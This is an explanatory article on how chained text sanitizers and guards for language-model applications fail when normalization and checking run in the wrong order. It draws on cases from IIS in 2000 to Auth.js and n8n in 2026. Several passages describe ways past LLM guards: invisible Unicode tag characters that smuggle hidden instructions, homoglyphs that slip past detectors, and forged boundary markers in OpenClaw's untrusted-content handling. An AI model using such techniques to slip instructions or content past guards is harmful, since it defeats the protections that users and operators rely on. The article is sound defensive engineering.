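# Canonicalization and ordering failures in chained text sanitizers for language models

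## What is a chain of text sanitizers, and why does text need one standard form?

Applications built on language models, the programs behind chatbots and software agents, rarely send a user's text straight to the model. The text first passes through a series of smaller programs. Some are sanitizers, which change text to make it safe by removing, replacing or escaping parts of it. Escaping means writing a special character in a notation that the next program will not interpret as a command. Other programs in the series are guards, which are filters or classifiers that check text going into or out of a language model and can block it. The model behind the guard is the target model. A chain is a fixed sequence of sanitizers and guards, each processing the text passed on by the previous one.

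Most kinds of sanitizing step are older than language models, and a step that works well alone can fail when combined with others. A sanitizer may rewrite text after a guard has approved it, or rewrite it so thoroughly beforehand that the guard can't detect what it is looking for. Many of these failures occur because the same words can be stored in several forms, and a program that looks for one form will miss the others. The usual remedy is to choose one form, called the canonical form, to represent all equivalent versions of a text. Canonicalization converts text to that form by decoding, Unicode normalization or other mappings.

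### One message through a typical chain

Suppose that a customer writes to a delivery company's chatbot: "This is Zoé Martin. Please refund the fish & chips in café.pdf."

The company's server receives a row of bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. The first step turns them into characters, and the second normalizes the characters. The customer's keyboard produced the é in her name as a single character. The é in the file name came from a Mac, where the Finder splits accented letters in file names into a plain letter and a separate accent, according to *Normalization*, an FAQ from the Unicode Consortium, the non-profit that maintains the Unicode standard. The two letters look alike on screen, but a program that compares them will find them different until normalization gives both the same form.

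The web form sent the ampersand as `&amp;`, the notation web pages use for it, and a decoding step turns this back into "&". Redaction then replaces sensitive or unwanted text with a placeholder or deletes it, so "Zoé Martin" becomes "NAME_1". A guard classifies the result as an ordinary refund request and lets it pass. The target model receives "This is NAME_1. Please refund the fish & chips in café.pdf" and generates an answer. Another check scans the answer for abuse or private data before the customer sees it.

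Real products differ in which of these steps they have. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a commercial guard layer that filters user inputs and model responses, but not the model's separate reasoning text. One filter scores content in six categories, including hate, violence and "prompt attack". Another looks for exact matches with a list of words, and a third finds private data using statistical detection and search patterns that the developer writes. Developers can run the whole layer without calling any model. They can also tag the user's input so that the guard evaluates only that part and skips system instructions, search results and earlier conversation. With this setting, the guard and the target model no longer process the same text.

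### Code points, bytes and look-alikes

Unicode gives each character a number called a code point, written as U+ followed by hexadecimal digits (base sixteen, with A to F standing for ten to fifteen). Capital A is U+0041. The Unicode Consortium's core specification provides for 1,114,112 code points. Version 18.0, which the Consortium released in September 2026, brought the number of encoded characters to 172,808.

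Computers store and send these numbers as bytes, most often in an encoding called UTF-8. *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646* (Yergeau, 2003) specifies that each code point takes one to four bytes. ASCII characters, which include unaccented letters, digits and basic punctuation, take one byte each, and higher code points take more. For example, é (U+00E9) becomes the two bytes C3 A9. Every code point has exactly one valid byte sequence, so UTF-8 already supplies a canonical form at the byte level, and decoders must protect against invalid sequences.

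Valid UTF-8 can still represent the same character in more than one way. Yergeau gives the example of é, which can be written as the single code point U+00E9 or as a plain e followed by a combining acute accent (U+0065 U+0301). UTF-8 encodes the first as C3 A9 and the second as 65 CC 81, and both are valid. Yergeau warned that such duplicates may have security consequences wherever programs match, search or sort text. Unicode deliberately included characters from older national and commercial character sets, some of which had a single character for é, so that text could be converted to those character sets and back without loss.

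An invisible character is a code point that normally displays as nothing. The Unicode Consortium's *Display of Unsupported Characters* lists several families of them: the zero-width space, the soft hyphen, joiners that control whether neighbouring letters connect, and variation selectors, which choose between two shapes of the character before them. Most have legitimate uses. For example, the Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives a six-letter Persian word that means "names of", but means "a letter" when a zero-width non-joiner is placed in the middle. A sanitizer that deletes every invisible character would therefore change "a letter" into "names of".

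Invisible characters are suspicious when they appear where they can have no function. Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026), in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, proposed defining such characters as "misplaced". Their definition covers a variation selector with no character before it to vary, and almost any immediate repetition, such as two zero-width joiners in a row. Unicode 18.0 recommends that software make improper variation selectors visible. As a reason, the Consortium cited research showing that invisible sequences can be used to attack AI applications.

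Homoglyphs cause the opposite difficulty, because the reader sees one text where the computer has two. A homoglyph is a character that looks like another but has a different code point. The Latin o, the Cyrillic o and the Greek omicron are nearly indistinguishable in most fonts, and a word that looks like "scope" can be written entirely in Cyrillic letters. Merging the look-alikes would break other things. The Unicode Consortium's *Security Issues FAQ* gives the example of the Latin B and the Greek Beta, which look the same as capitals but have the lower-case forms b and β. If they were merged, a program could not lower-case the letter without knowing the language. According to the same FAQ, look-alike characters account for a small share of phishing cases, and plain misleading names account for far more.

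### What the four normalization forms do

The Unicode standard handles the two ways of writing é through normalization. Its four forms, NFC, NFD, NFKC and NFKD, are based on two kinds of equivalence. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines canonical equivalence as holding between sequences that represent the same abstract character and should always look and behave the same when displayed correctly. The two ways of writing é are canonically equivalent. Compatibility equivalence is weaker, since the characters may differ in appearance or behaviour. For example, the single character ﬁ, a ligature joining f and i, is compatibility-equivalent to the two letters "fi".

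All four forms start by breaking every composite character into its parts, repeating this if the parts are themselves composite, and then sorting accents and other marks into a fixed order. NFD and NFKD stop there. NFC and NFKC then join letters and marks back into a single character where the standard has one. The K (for "compatibility") marks the two forms that also break up characters such as the ligature.

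| Form | Breaks up compatibility characters? | Joins letters and marks again? | Result for é (U+00E9) | Result for the ligature ﬁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFC | no | yes | é, one code point | ﬁ, unchanged |
| NFD | no | no | e + accent, two code points | ﬁ, unchanged |
| NFKC | yes | yes | é, one code point | f + i |
| NFKD | yes | no | e + accent, two code points | f + i |

The choice of form matters little for most text, and plain ASCII text is identical in all four. But NFKC and NFKD can change a text's meaning. They turn a superscript 5 into an ordinary 5, so 2⁵, which is 32, becomes 25. The Consortium therefore warns in its annex that these two forms "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text" and compares them to converting text to upper or lower case, which helps identify a word but also alters it. It generally recommends NFC for ordinary text and NFKC for identifiers such as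 user names, especially where security is a concern.

A chatbot's input is ordinary text, in which a superscript may matter, but a guard also needs to match it against known patterns. Normalization has limits too. For example, no normalization form merges the Latin o with the Cyrillic о.

### Repeating and reordering steps

Lower-casing a text twice gives the same result as lower-casing it once. A step like this, which changes nothing when it runs a second time, is idempotent. Adding an exclamation mark is not idempotent, because each run adds another. The formula for idempotence is f(f(x)) = f(x). The Unicode Consortium used it in a 2014 draft of a security report, with the absolute value |x| as an example and x + 1 as a counterexample. That report has not been maintained since 2014, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Stabilized Technical Report*, but the formula still holds.

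Unicode normalization is now idempotent. Between versions 3.0 and 4.0.1 of the standard, however, a few exceptional strings needed two passes to reach a stable form, and the Unicode Consortium issued a correction. The Consortium's security FAQ refers to a case in which an incorrect implementation of idempotence in the handling of user names allowed a security breach.

A fixed point is a text that a step, or a whole chain, leaves unchanged. For example, lower-casing turns "DELETE" into "delete", which is a fixed point because lower-casing it again changes nothing. The Unicode annex defines normalized text in this way, so a string is in NFC if and only if converting it to NFC returns the identical string. A step is therefore idempotent exactly when every output is a fixed point of that step. Any sanitizer can be tested for this by running it on its own output and checking whether the text changes.

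Two steps commute if both orders of applying them give the same result on every input. Lower-casing commutes with removing full stops from the start of a text, since neither affects what the other looks for. Now take two very similar steps, one that removes all full stops from the start of a text and one that removes all hyphens from the start, and give them the string ".-.-note":

- Full stops first, then hyphens: the text becomes "-.-note" and then ".-note".
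- Hyphens first, then full stops: the first step finds nothing at the start to remove, and the second leaves "-.-note".

So the two steps do not commute. Each is idempotent, but the chain is not, because a second pass in the first order turns ".-note" into "note", which further passes leave unchanged. Testing each step separately therefore does not show whether the chain settles after one pass.

The Unicode standard *Unicode Security Mechanisms* contains a serious case of the same kind. To detect homoglyphs, it reduces each string to a "skeleton", in which one agreed character replaces all its look-alikes. For text that mixes writing directions, the procedure must also put the characters in the order they appear on screen. Replacing a character can change its direction, so the result can depend on which step comes first. The standard requires the reordering to come before the replacement.

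### Two steps in two orders

The smallest chain that shows why order matters for safety has two steps. One converts text to lower case, and the other blocks any text containing the lowercase word "delete". Text that passes goes to a program that carries out commands.

| Order | What the check reads when the input is "DELETE" | Verdict | What the next program receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check, then lower-case | "DELETE" | passes | "delete" |
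| Lower-case, then check | "delete" | stopped | nothing |

Neither step is faulty. The check correctly reports that "DELETE" does not contain "delete", and the lower-casing step correctly converts the text to lower case. But in the first order, the check runs before the text is changed, so the program acts on text that was never checked. Casual testing would miss this fault because both orders stop "delete" and pass "hello". The two chains can give different results only for an input that lower-casing changes, meaning one that is not a fixed point of lower-casing.

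As the example shows, a check protects a system only if it reads the same text the system later acts on. Secure-coding guides therefore tell programmers to normalize untrusted input before validating it. The SEI, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, gives this rule for Java, and OpenSSF's *Canonicalize Input Before Validating* gives it for Python. The standard catalogue of software weaknesses also has a separate entry for validating before normalizing.

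Canonicalizing first is not enough, however, because two components can both do so and still disagree if they canonicalize differently. For example, lower-casing the German word "Fluß" (river) gives "fluß", but upper-casing it first gives "FLUSS", which then lower-cases to "fluss". In an example from the 2014 draft, a user registry compares names exactly as typed, while the access control normalizes them before comparing. A newcomer can then register a name that the registry accepts as new but the access control treats as identical to an existing user's, and so gain that user's rights, even though each module applies its own rule consistently.

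It is harder to say whether the principle can hold when the chain's output goes to a language model. A program that executes commands acts on an exact string, which a designer can identify, but a language model can treat "DELETE", "delete" and many other spellings as the same request even if no step in the chain has converted one into another.

### Block, repair or flag

A filter that finds a problem in a text can block the text, repair it and send on the changed version, or flag it by passing it on unchanged with a warning to a person or a later step. AWS's guard layer offers all three responses, depending on the filter. It blocks listed words, blocks or masks private data, and can block or flag answers that the source documents do not support.

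Blocking is the simplest to reason about because it creates no new text. Its drawback is that a customer with an innocent message can get a refusal that the developer wrote in advance. Flagging also leaves the text unchanged, but it protects nobody unless a person or program acts on the flag. Freytag and colleagues chose flagging for misplaced invisible characters. They say software should show these characters to the user as a missing glyph, the empty box that stands for a character the font lacks, rather than interpret them or silently ignore them.

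Repair is the most attractive response for a working product because the customer still gets an answer. It is also the response that makes order matter, because it produces a text that no earlier step has checked, so an earlier guard's approval doesn't apply to it. A guard placed after the repair checks the right text, but the repair may have removed evidence that the guard would have used.

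## What goes wrong when a check runs before the text has stopped changing?

Changing a text after a check has approved it is an old mistake in software, known as "early validation". MITRE, an American non-profit, lists it as number 179 in its Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the kinds of mistake that make software vulnerable. MITRE's *CWE-179* defines it as validating input before applying protection mechanisms that modify it. An attacker can then send text that is harmless when the check runs but becomes dangerous when the program modifies it.

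CWE-179 has two narrower entries. MITRE's *CWE-180* covers programs that validate input before canonicalizing it, and *CWE-181* covers programs that validate input before filtering it (removing unwanted characters, as a sanitizer does). Canonicalization is often a routine conversion that nobody wrote with security in mind, and a programmer may not know it happens. A filter, by contrast, is a deliberate safety measure, so under CWE-181 one protection defeats another. MITRE calls CWE-181 "probably under-studied".

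### Two textbook examples

MITRE illustrates CWE-180 with a Java program that should return only paths inside a folder called /safe_dir/. The program checks that the path begins with "/safe_dir/", then converts it to its canonical form and returns the result. The path "/safe_dir/../" passes this check because it begins with the right characters. But two dots in a path mean "go up one folder", so canonicalization shortens the path to "/", the top of the file system, and the program returns that.

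The example for CWE-181 is a script that creates a new folder inside a user's folder. The script refuses any name that contains two dots in a row, then deletes every tilde (~) because other scripts use that character to recognise user folders. The name ".~." passes the check because its dots are not adjacent, but deleting the tilde turns it into "..".

Swapping the two steps cures both programs:

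| Input | Check first, then change | Change first, then check |
|---|---|---|
| path "/safe_dir/../" | passes, then becomes "/" | becomes "/", and the check refuses it |
| folder name ".~." | passes, then becomes ".." | becomes "..", and the check refuses it |

MITRE's corrected code for the path both tests and returns the canonical form, so the rest of the program uses the form that passed the check. For the folder name, swapping the two steps is enough because deleting tildes cannot produce a new tilde. Deleting longer sequences is riskier because the leftover pieces can join to form the deleted sequence again. The catalogue lists this weakness separately as CWE-182.

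The general rule in CWE-179 is to validate data after the program has canonicalized and cleansed it. For a chain of sanitizers and guards, that means decoding and normalizing first, then removing or replacing text, and checking last. MITRE also advises against decoding the same input twice, which it lists as a separate weakness, CWE-174.

A step that doesn't look like a conversion can still undo an earlier check. In one real case listed by MITRE, a product changed the first two letters of a file extension after its security check, which let attackers bypass authentication by requesting a different extension. In another, a database that couldn't convert a character also consumed an extra one, which could be the escape character a sanitizer had added to make the query safe.

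The location a path leads to can change even when its text stays the same. GCVE's *CWE-180*, a page in a public vulnerability database, reproduces a March 2025 advisory about a Rust library for unpacking zip archives. An archive could contain a symbolic link (a file-system entry that redirects to another folder), followed by a file whose path ran through that link. The library did not check where the path finally led, so unpacking could overwrite files outside the intended folder. Version 2.3.0 fixed the fault.

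### The IIS flaw of October 2000

The best-known case of early validation occurred in Internet Information Server (IIS), Microsoft's web server. In a security bulletin rated critical and published on 17 October 2000, Microsoft (2000) blamed "a canonicalization error" in versions 4.0 and 5.0.

CERT/CC's *Microsoft IIS 4.0 / 5.0 vulnerable to directory traversal* (2000) explains that Microsoft's IIS web server was designed to refuse any web address that used "../" to climb out of a site's web folders. This check failed when a visitor wrote the same address with certain Unicode encodings. The visitor could then read files elsewhere on the same drive and run programs there under the account IIS used for anonymous visitors, which by default could run most operating-system commands. According to Microsoft, an attacker could also upload code and run it.

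A security researcher known as rain forest puppy (2000) described the discovery in *IIS %c1%1c remote command execution*, a post on the software security mailing list Bugtraq. Somebody had posted on a public forum an address that ran commands on a server in China, but other readers could not reproduce it. The address also failed on rain forest puppy's test server, but it worked on a dozen sites that used foreign character sets. He wrote a script that tried 65,535 values in place of the suspicious part of the address. Two of them worked, and after reading about UTF-8 he identified them as overlong encodings of the slash and the backslash.

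An overlong encoding uses more bytes than a character needs. In UTF-8, an ASCII character is a seven-bit number stored in one byte. A two-byte sequence has room for eleven bits, so it can store the same number with zeros in front, just as 7 can be written as 007. The capital letter A, normally the single byte 41 in hexadecimal, would become the two bytes C1 81. A strict decoder rejects this sequence as invalid, but one that doesn't check for padding outputs an A, so several byte sequences can produce the same character.

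IIS searched the address for "../" and found nothing, because the slash was encoded as an overlong sequence. It approved the address and then decoded it, and its lax decoder turned the overlong sequence into an ordinary slash. The file system received "../" and followed the path outside the web folder. IIS seemed to decode "after path checking, rather than before", as rain forest puppy put it.

The next day Weimer (2000), of the University of Stuttgart's computer-emergency team, replied on the same list that the wrong order was only part of the problem. IIS also had a poorly implemented decoder, which accepted overlong sequences even though the UTF-8 specification of the time already declared them invalid. He added that the Netscape Communicator web browser and a lot of free software appeared to have broken decoders too.

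Both men were right, and either repair would have stopped this attack. If IIS had decoded the address before checking it, the check would have found an ordinary slash and rejected the address. If IIS had kept its order but used a strict decoder, the overlong slash would never have become a slash, and the check already looked for the only valid form. Microsoft's patch worked by "treating the malformed URL as invalid", which matches Weimer's diagnosis.

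Ordering the steps correctly is the more general repair. A strict decoder removes duplicate encodings that the standard forbids, but it doesn't stop a later step from converting valid characters into dangerous ones, as NFKC does with many compatibility characters. To catch those, the check has to run after the conversion.

Microsoft had released the patch two months earlier, in August 2000, to fix another flaw. It described that flaw as completely different, although both involved canonicalization. Administrators who had installed the patch were already safe. Others could check for break-ins by searching the server's event log for successful requests containing "/../", which should never succeed. The advice implies that the log recorded addresses after decoding, so it showed the sequence that the check had missed.

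Versions of the Unicode standard up to 3.0 forbade software to generate overlong forms but did not forbid it to interpret them, as Davis (2004) explains in the first draft of what became the Unicode Consortium's security report. A decoder could therefore follow the Unicode standard while accepting sequences that the separate UTF-8 specification ruled out. Version 3.1, published in 2001, changed the definition of UTF-8 and forbade conformant software to interpret overlong forms of any character in the first 65,536 code points, which include the slash and the backslash.

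Davis used the case to describe a common design in which a "gatekeeper" checks incoming data and every component behind it treats that data as safe. The design fails when a later component treats two texts as identical but the gatekeeper flags only one of them as unsafe. In his draft, Davis recommended that every UTF-8 decoder in a system conform to the latest version of Unicode. He also listed related exploits that he still planned to describe, including ones based on Unicode normalization and case mapping.

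### The same fault in 2026

A July 2026 advisory, which GCVE reproduces with a severity of critical, describes a normalization-based exploit affecting Auth.js, an open-source library that handles website logins. One of the library's options e-mails a sign-in link to the address a user types in, so the user needs no password.

Auth.js checked that the email address contained exactly one @ sign, but it did not apply Unicode normalization first. NFKC and NFKD convert at least one other Unicode character into an ordinary @, so an address with one ordinary @ and one such character could pass the check. Most mail software that supports international addresses normalizes them before sending. It then found two @ signs and could deliver the sign-in link to a different mailbox from the one the website intended. An attacker who knew a customer's address could use this to obtain the customer's sign-in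 link and take over the account without the customer clicking on anything.

A strict UTF-8 decoder would not have helped, because every character in the address was valid. The fault was also harder to see than the one in IIS, which did both the checking and the decoding. With Auth.js, the conversion happened in third-party mail software, so a programmer who reviewed only the login library would have found a sensible check and no later step that changed the address. Sites whose mail software did not normalize addresses were not affected.

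The corrected library applies NFKC before it validates, so any extra @ appears before the check runs. The advisory's alternative for sites that could not upgrade was to reject every address with non-ASCII characters. This excludes some legitimate users, but the check no longer depends on what the mail software does.

Other vulnerability records from September to November 2026 describe the same fault in very different programs. Most of the cases below come from the *CWE-180* page in the database of CIRCL, a Luxembourg centre that responds to computer incidents. The stoatchat case comes from GCVE.

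| Software | What the check examined | What changed afterwards | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| stoatchat, a chat platform | the user name as typed | Unicode cleaning turned permitted letters into forbidden characters and made some names too long | 0.15.5 |
| Contao, a system for managing websites | a file path with some characters still encoded | decoding produced a path outside the permitted folder | 5.3.54, 5.7.17 and 6.0.6 |
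| CGI, a web library for Perl | a redirect address, which the application had checked | the library decoded it again and could send the visitor to another site | 5.00 |
| Loofah, an HTML sanitizer for Ruby | the first reading of a style rule | rebuilding the rule decoded escaped characters and could create a live link | 2.25.3 |
| Vite, a development server | a file request with extra parameters at the end | removing the parameters left the name of a forbidden file | 6.4.5 |

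Loofah's sanitizer parsed the text and found it safe, but introduced the danger when it wrote out the result as new text, which was not checked. Length limits can fail in a similar way, as the stoatchat case shows. Normalization can turn one character into several, so text that passed a length check can later exceed the limit.

### How common is early validation?

By mid-November 2026, CIRCL listed 95 records under CWE-180. GCVE's page had listed 74 a month earlier. Both lists seem to mix CVE entries with GitHub advisories, so some flaws may be counted twice. *CWE-180*, a page on Radical Notion's commercial aggregator site, lists 45 CVE entries, 39 from 2026 and 3 from 2025.

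The jump from 3 to 39 probably overstates the change. Whoever files a record chooses its weakness number, so the count would rise if filers used CWE-180 more often, even if programmers made no more mistakes than before. The totals are also tiny compared with the number of known vulnerabilities. GitHub alone issued 7,868 records in 180 days, according to CIRCL. The label almost certainly misses many cases, because people who report a flaw often classify it by its effect. MITRE says that most reports of early validation concern paths that escape their folder, which have their own category.

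MITRE's entry on CWE-179, first drafted in 2006, predicts that early validation errors will appear more often as secure programming becomes more widespread, because they usually come from badly implemented defences. The 2026 records fit this prediction well, since Auth.js, Contao, Loofah and Vite all had a protective check but ran it at the wrong point. They cannot confirm it, because a program without any check cannot have this weakness. Better evidence comes from software whose developers repaired a defence and found another hole in it. CIRCL describes an October 2026 flaw in baserCMS, a system for building websites, as the third bypass of the same protections. This time the program checked a path before decoding it.

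### Early validation in agent software

OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers, has gone through a similar series of repairs. It processes web pages and attached files that strangers may have written. According to its documentation, OpenClaw puts boundary markers around such content before passing it to the language model, to show that everything between them came from outside.

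The markers are ordinary text, so an untrusted document can contain imitations of them. OpenClaw runs a sanitizer that finds and neutralises these imitations in incoming content. An early version searched for too few spellings. One repair extended the search to markers with different spacing. Another made the sanitizer strip zero-width characters and soft hyphens, which had prevented a match when they appeared inside a marker. This is CWE-180 in a new setting, since the search ran on text that was not yet in canonical form.

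These variants would have been harmless with a conventional parser, which ignores any marker that is not spelled exactly right. A language model may well treat an approximate marker as a real one, so the developers have to guess which spellings the model will treat as equivalent, and no standard lists them.

Stripping the invisible characters appears to have led to the next fault. According to Wu Long's blog post *Invisible Characters, Visible Damage*, which is based on a report in OpenClaw's public issue tracker, the sanitizer searched for imitation markers in a copy of the text without invisible characters, then made replacements at the same positions in the original. But deleting a character shifts everything after it, so later positions in the copy did not match those in the original. The sanitizer could therefore overwrite other text and leave the imitation marker in place.

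The steps here were in the correct order, with the search after canonicalization. The mistake was discarding the canonical text and continuing with the original. Wu Long describes fixing this by making the replacements in the canonical text and passing that on. A CIRCL record of November 2026 describes a similar fault in the Node.js connection software from MongoDB, a database company. The software checked each server name against the expected domain but then built the connection address from the original name, in which certain characters could cut the name short. Someone able to forge the server list could divert the connection to their own machine. Version 7.8.0 fixes the fault.

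Running a check too early has also undermined permission controls in other agent and automation software. n8n is a platform for automated workflows, including ones that use language models, and a workflow can pause until a particular person approves the next action. According to GCVE's October 2026 record, n8n chose how to validate an approval before it normalized the reference to the paused step. An attacker with a token for resuming the workflow could use an alternative form of the reference to approve an action that only somebody else was supposed to approve. The workflow then continued with its owner's credentials and in some cases could run commands. Versions 2.41.4 and 2.42.1 fixed this.

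OpenClaw also had a permission fault. *Unicode canonicalization drift in node metadata policy classification could broaden node allowlists* (2026), which its developers published in March 2026, describes the flaw. Devices that a user has paired with the agent report their type, which OpenClaw uses to decide which commands to allow on them. If a device described itself with look-alike Unicode characters, one part of the software could accept the description as unchanged while another classified it differently and allowed more commands than it should have. The flaw is rated moderate in severity, and only a device that the user had already paired could exploit it. Version 2026.3.1 made the canonicalization of these descriptions more resistant to look-alikes.

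## Why does normalizing first not settle the matter?

The usual advice for preventing these faults is to normalize text before checking it. *Let's talk about usernames*, a guide for web programmers, recommends NFKC normalization for usernames, as the Unicode Consortium does for identifiers. Django, a widely used Python web framework, applies NFKC in its standard form for creating accounts, so programmers who use that form follow the advice automatically.

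Normalizing first is good advice and would have stopped the Auth.js exploit, but it leaves four gaps. NFKC leaves some deceptive characters unchanged. When it is chained with other conversions, running the chain a second time can change the result again. Joining two normalized texts can produce text that is not normalized. Normalization can also make a text much longer, which defeats an earlier length check. More aggressive cleaning closes some of these gaps, but it damages ordinary text in many languages.

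### Characters that NFKC does not convert

NFKC does not merge look-alikes from different scripts, so the Latin a and the Cyrillic а stay different. In *Create countermeasure against "Unicode forgery"*, a bug report for the chat server Prosody, Leister described a user who had registered the name "admin" with a Cyrillic а. The server treated it as a separate name, but users seemed to see only one "admin".

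Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, measured how much NFKC helps against homoglyphs, using a detector of AI-written text rather than a safety guard. When they replaced some of the letters in machine-written passages with homoglyphs, 41% of the passages got past the detector. Applying NFKC first did not change that figure. Replacing common homoglyphs with their Latin counterparts cut it to 2%.

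Guards that classify text may have the same weakness, because homoglyphs turn common word fragments into ones that rarely appear in a classifier's training data. The size of the effect is uncertain, because Creanga and Dinu tested homoglyph cleaning only in English and on one detector, which was unreliable even on unaltered text. At its default setting, it labelled 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts as machine-written.

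NFKC also leaves tag characters in place. These are invisible code points between U+E0000 and U+E007F, originally meant to mark the language of a text. According to AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, language models can read and act on them, so an e-mail can contain an instruction that its recipient cannot see. NFKC has no equivalent characters to convert them into, as trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter* explains, so a sanitizer has to remove them by their code-point range.

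Each kind of disguise needs its own cleaning step. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) cleaned altered documents before passing them to nine detectors of AI-written text. They removed zero-width characters, replaced homoglyphs using a table of 47 pairs, and then applied NFKC. Each step repaired only the kind of change it was designed for.

Even a table made for a known set of homoglyphs can miss some of them. Shill and Nandi designed theirs around the substitutions in one of their test collections, but it omitted one of the two characters that replaced a capital I. Only 31% of those documents were restored exactly. The detectors still recovered 86% to 104% of their normal detection rate despite the remaining differences. A filter that looks for exact words would be more affected by them.

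The order of the steps can also matter. According to *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, a programmer's blog post, NFKC and the Unicode Consortium's table of look-alikes convert 31 characters differently. One is the long s (ſ) of old printed books. NFKC converts it to s, the letter it stands for, while the look-alike table converts it to f, the letter it resembles, so the result depends on which step runs first.

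Programmers have not settled on one order either. The Python library translit, which converts text between scripts, applies NFKC before it replaces look-alikes. The detector in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) replaces look-alikes first, using its own table.

### Rules that need a second pass

NFKC is idempotent on its own, but a chain that combines it with lower-casing may not be. Saint-Andre and Blanchet (2017), in *PRECIS Framework*, dealt with this problem in a standard for user names, passwords and nicknames that contain Unicode characters. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, published it as RFC 8264. Software that follows the standard must apply its rules in this order:

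1. Convert the full-width and half-width characters of East Asian text to their ordinary forms.
2. Make any additional replacements, such as turning unusual spaces into ordinary ones.
3. Convert capitals to lower case, if the service ignores case.
4. Apply Unicode normalization.
5. Apply any rule about writing direction.
6. Check that the standard allows every code point.

The check comes last, in line with MITRE's general rule. But lower-casing comes before normalization, so one pass is not always enough. For example, Unicode gives the mathematical bold capital A (𝐀, U+1D400) no lower-case form, so lower-casing leaves it unchanged. NFKC then turns it into an ordinary capital A, which only a second pass converts to lower case.

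| Pass | Text at the start | After lower-casing | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 𝐀 | 𝐀 | A |
| 2 | A | a | a |
| 3 | a | a | a |

For this symbol, normalizing before lower-casing would work in one pass. Saint-Andre and Blanchet kept the order of earlier standards, partly so that programmers could reuse existing code. They acknowledge that the procedure may not be idempotent and recommend repeating it until the text stops changing. If the text is still changing after three additional passes, the software should reject it.

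Every text that passes this procedure is a fixed point, so another component can apply the same rules again without altering it. The rejection is essential to that guarantee, because software that stopped after the fourth pass and kept the result could hand on a text that the next component would change.

Unstable results seem to be uncommon. The standard's warning grew out of a discussion on its working group's mailing list. Saint-Andre (2017, *Enforcement as an Idempotent operation*) was replying there to William Fisher, who had tested the rules and found that only the nickname rules could fail to be idempotent. Fisher attributed this to their use of NFKC.

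The standard recommends NFC. For identifiers such as user names, it also forbids any character that NFKC would change if that character is still present at the final check. A bold A in a user name therefore produces an error message before any later component can convert it.

### How Spotify's user names changed on a second pass

In *Creative usernames and Spotify account hijacking* (2013), the music-streaming company Spotify described what can happen without such a safeguard. Some years earlier, a user had claimed on the company's support forum that he and a friend could take over other people's accounts. The forum manager challenged him to prove it on the manager's own account, which within minutes had a new playlist and a new password.

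Spotify distinguished between a verbatim user name, as the person typed it, and a canonical one, which had to be unique. "BigBird" and "bigbird" had the same canonical name, so only one person could register it. Spotify took the conversion from Twisted, an open-source Python library, and relied on it to be idempotent, but it was not idempotent for certain raised capital letters. One pass turned them into ordinary capitals and a second turned those into lower case, as with the bold A.

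In Spotify's hypothetical example, the victim's username was "bigbird". An attacker could register the same name in raised capitals. The conversion ran once and gave "BIGBIRD", which nobody had taken, so Spotify created the account. When the attacker asked to reset the password, the conversion again ran once, and the reset link went to the attacker's e-mail address. But when the attacker used the link, the conversion ran a second time and gave "bigbird", so the new password was set on the victim's account.

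Spotify stopped creating accounts while it investigated. It then reopened registration with a temporary rule that accepted a name only if the conversion left it unchanged. This was safe but so strict that it refused even "BigBird". The permanent fix ran the conversion twice and rejected a name only if the second pass changed the result of the first, so "BigBird" was allowed again. RFC 8264 would also prevent the takeover by rejecting the raised capitals, because it forbids characters in user names that NFKC would change.

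The fault came from a seemingly unrelated upgrade of the Python programming language from version 2.4 to 2.5. Twisted's conversion covered only the characters in Unicode 3.2, which did not include the raised capitals. Under Python 2.4, Twisted reported an error for characters outside that set. Under Python 2.5, it converted the names incorrectly without reporting an error. Twisted 11.0.0 fixed the fault.

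Standard normalization can also vary between Unicode versions. The Unicode Consortium guarantees the same result in every version since 4.1, but only for characters that exist in the versions being compared. If two components in a chain use different versions, they may normalize a recently added character differently. RFC 8264 avoids this by forbidding any code point that is unassigned in the software's version of Unicode.

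### Joining, decoding and length

Joining two normalized strings can produce one that is not normalized. The Unicode Consortium warns that this can happen with all four normalization forms. For example, the letter a and a combining circumflex are each in NFC on their own, but when they are joined, NFC requires the single character â. NFD has the same problem because it puts combining marks in a fixed order. If one string ends with an a and a circumflex and the next begins with a combining dot below, the joined string is not in NFD, because the dot must come before the circumflex.

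Applications built on language models often join text, for instance when they insert a user's message and search results into a template. Suppose a program normalizes each piece separately, and one piece ends in "cafe" while the next begins with a combining acute accent. A filter that looks for "café" with a single-character é will miss the word in the joined text.

This is probably the least serious of the four gaps because it is easy to repair. A program can normalize again after joining texts, and it needs to process only a few characters around each join. Cutting a normalized text into parts requires no repair because each part remains normalized.

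Decoding can undo normalization in a similar way. Web pages can represent a character by its number, so `&#x0301;` stands for a combining acute accent. The string `a&#x0301;` contains only ASCII characters, so no normalization form changes it. Decoding it later produces an a followed by a separate accent, which is not in NFC. A chain should therefore decode text before normalizing it.

Length is a larger problem. According to the Unicode Consortium's FAQ, the character that grows most under NFKC is U+FDFA (ﷺ), an Arabic blessing that Muslims write after the name of the Prophet Muhammad. NFKC spells out the phrase in 15 letters and 3 spaces, so one code point becomes 18. In UTF-8, each of those letters takes two bytes and each space takes one, so the text grows from 3 bytes to 33, or 11 times its original size.

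A message that passes a limit of 1,000 characters before NFKC could have 18,000 afterwards. If a later guard reads only the beginning of a long text, most of the message could go unchecked. NFC reduces the problem but can still triple the length of some texts. The limit that protects later steps therefore has to apply after normalization, though an earlier limit is still useful for keeping enormous inputs away from the normalizer.

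### What cleaning does to legitimate text

Cleaning more thoroughly to close these gaps can damage legitimate text. NFKC alone turns the character ¼ into a 1, a slash and a 4, so "1¼ cups" of flour becomes "11⁄4 cups". Steps that delete invisible characters or replace look-alikes do more damage.

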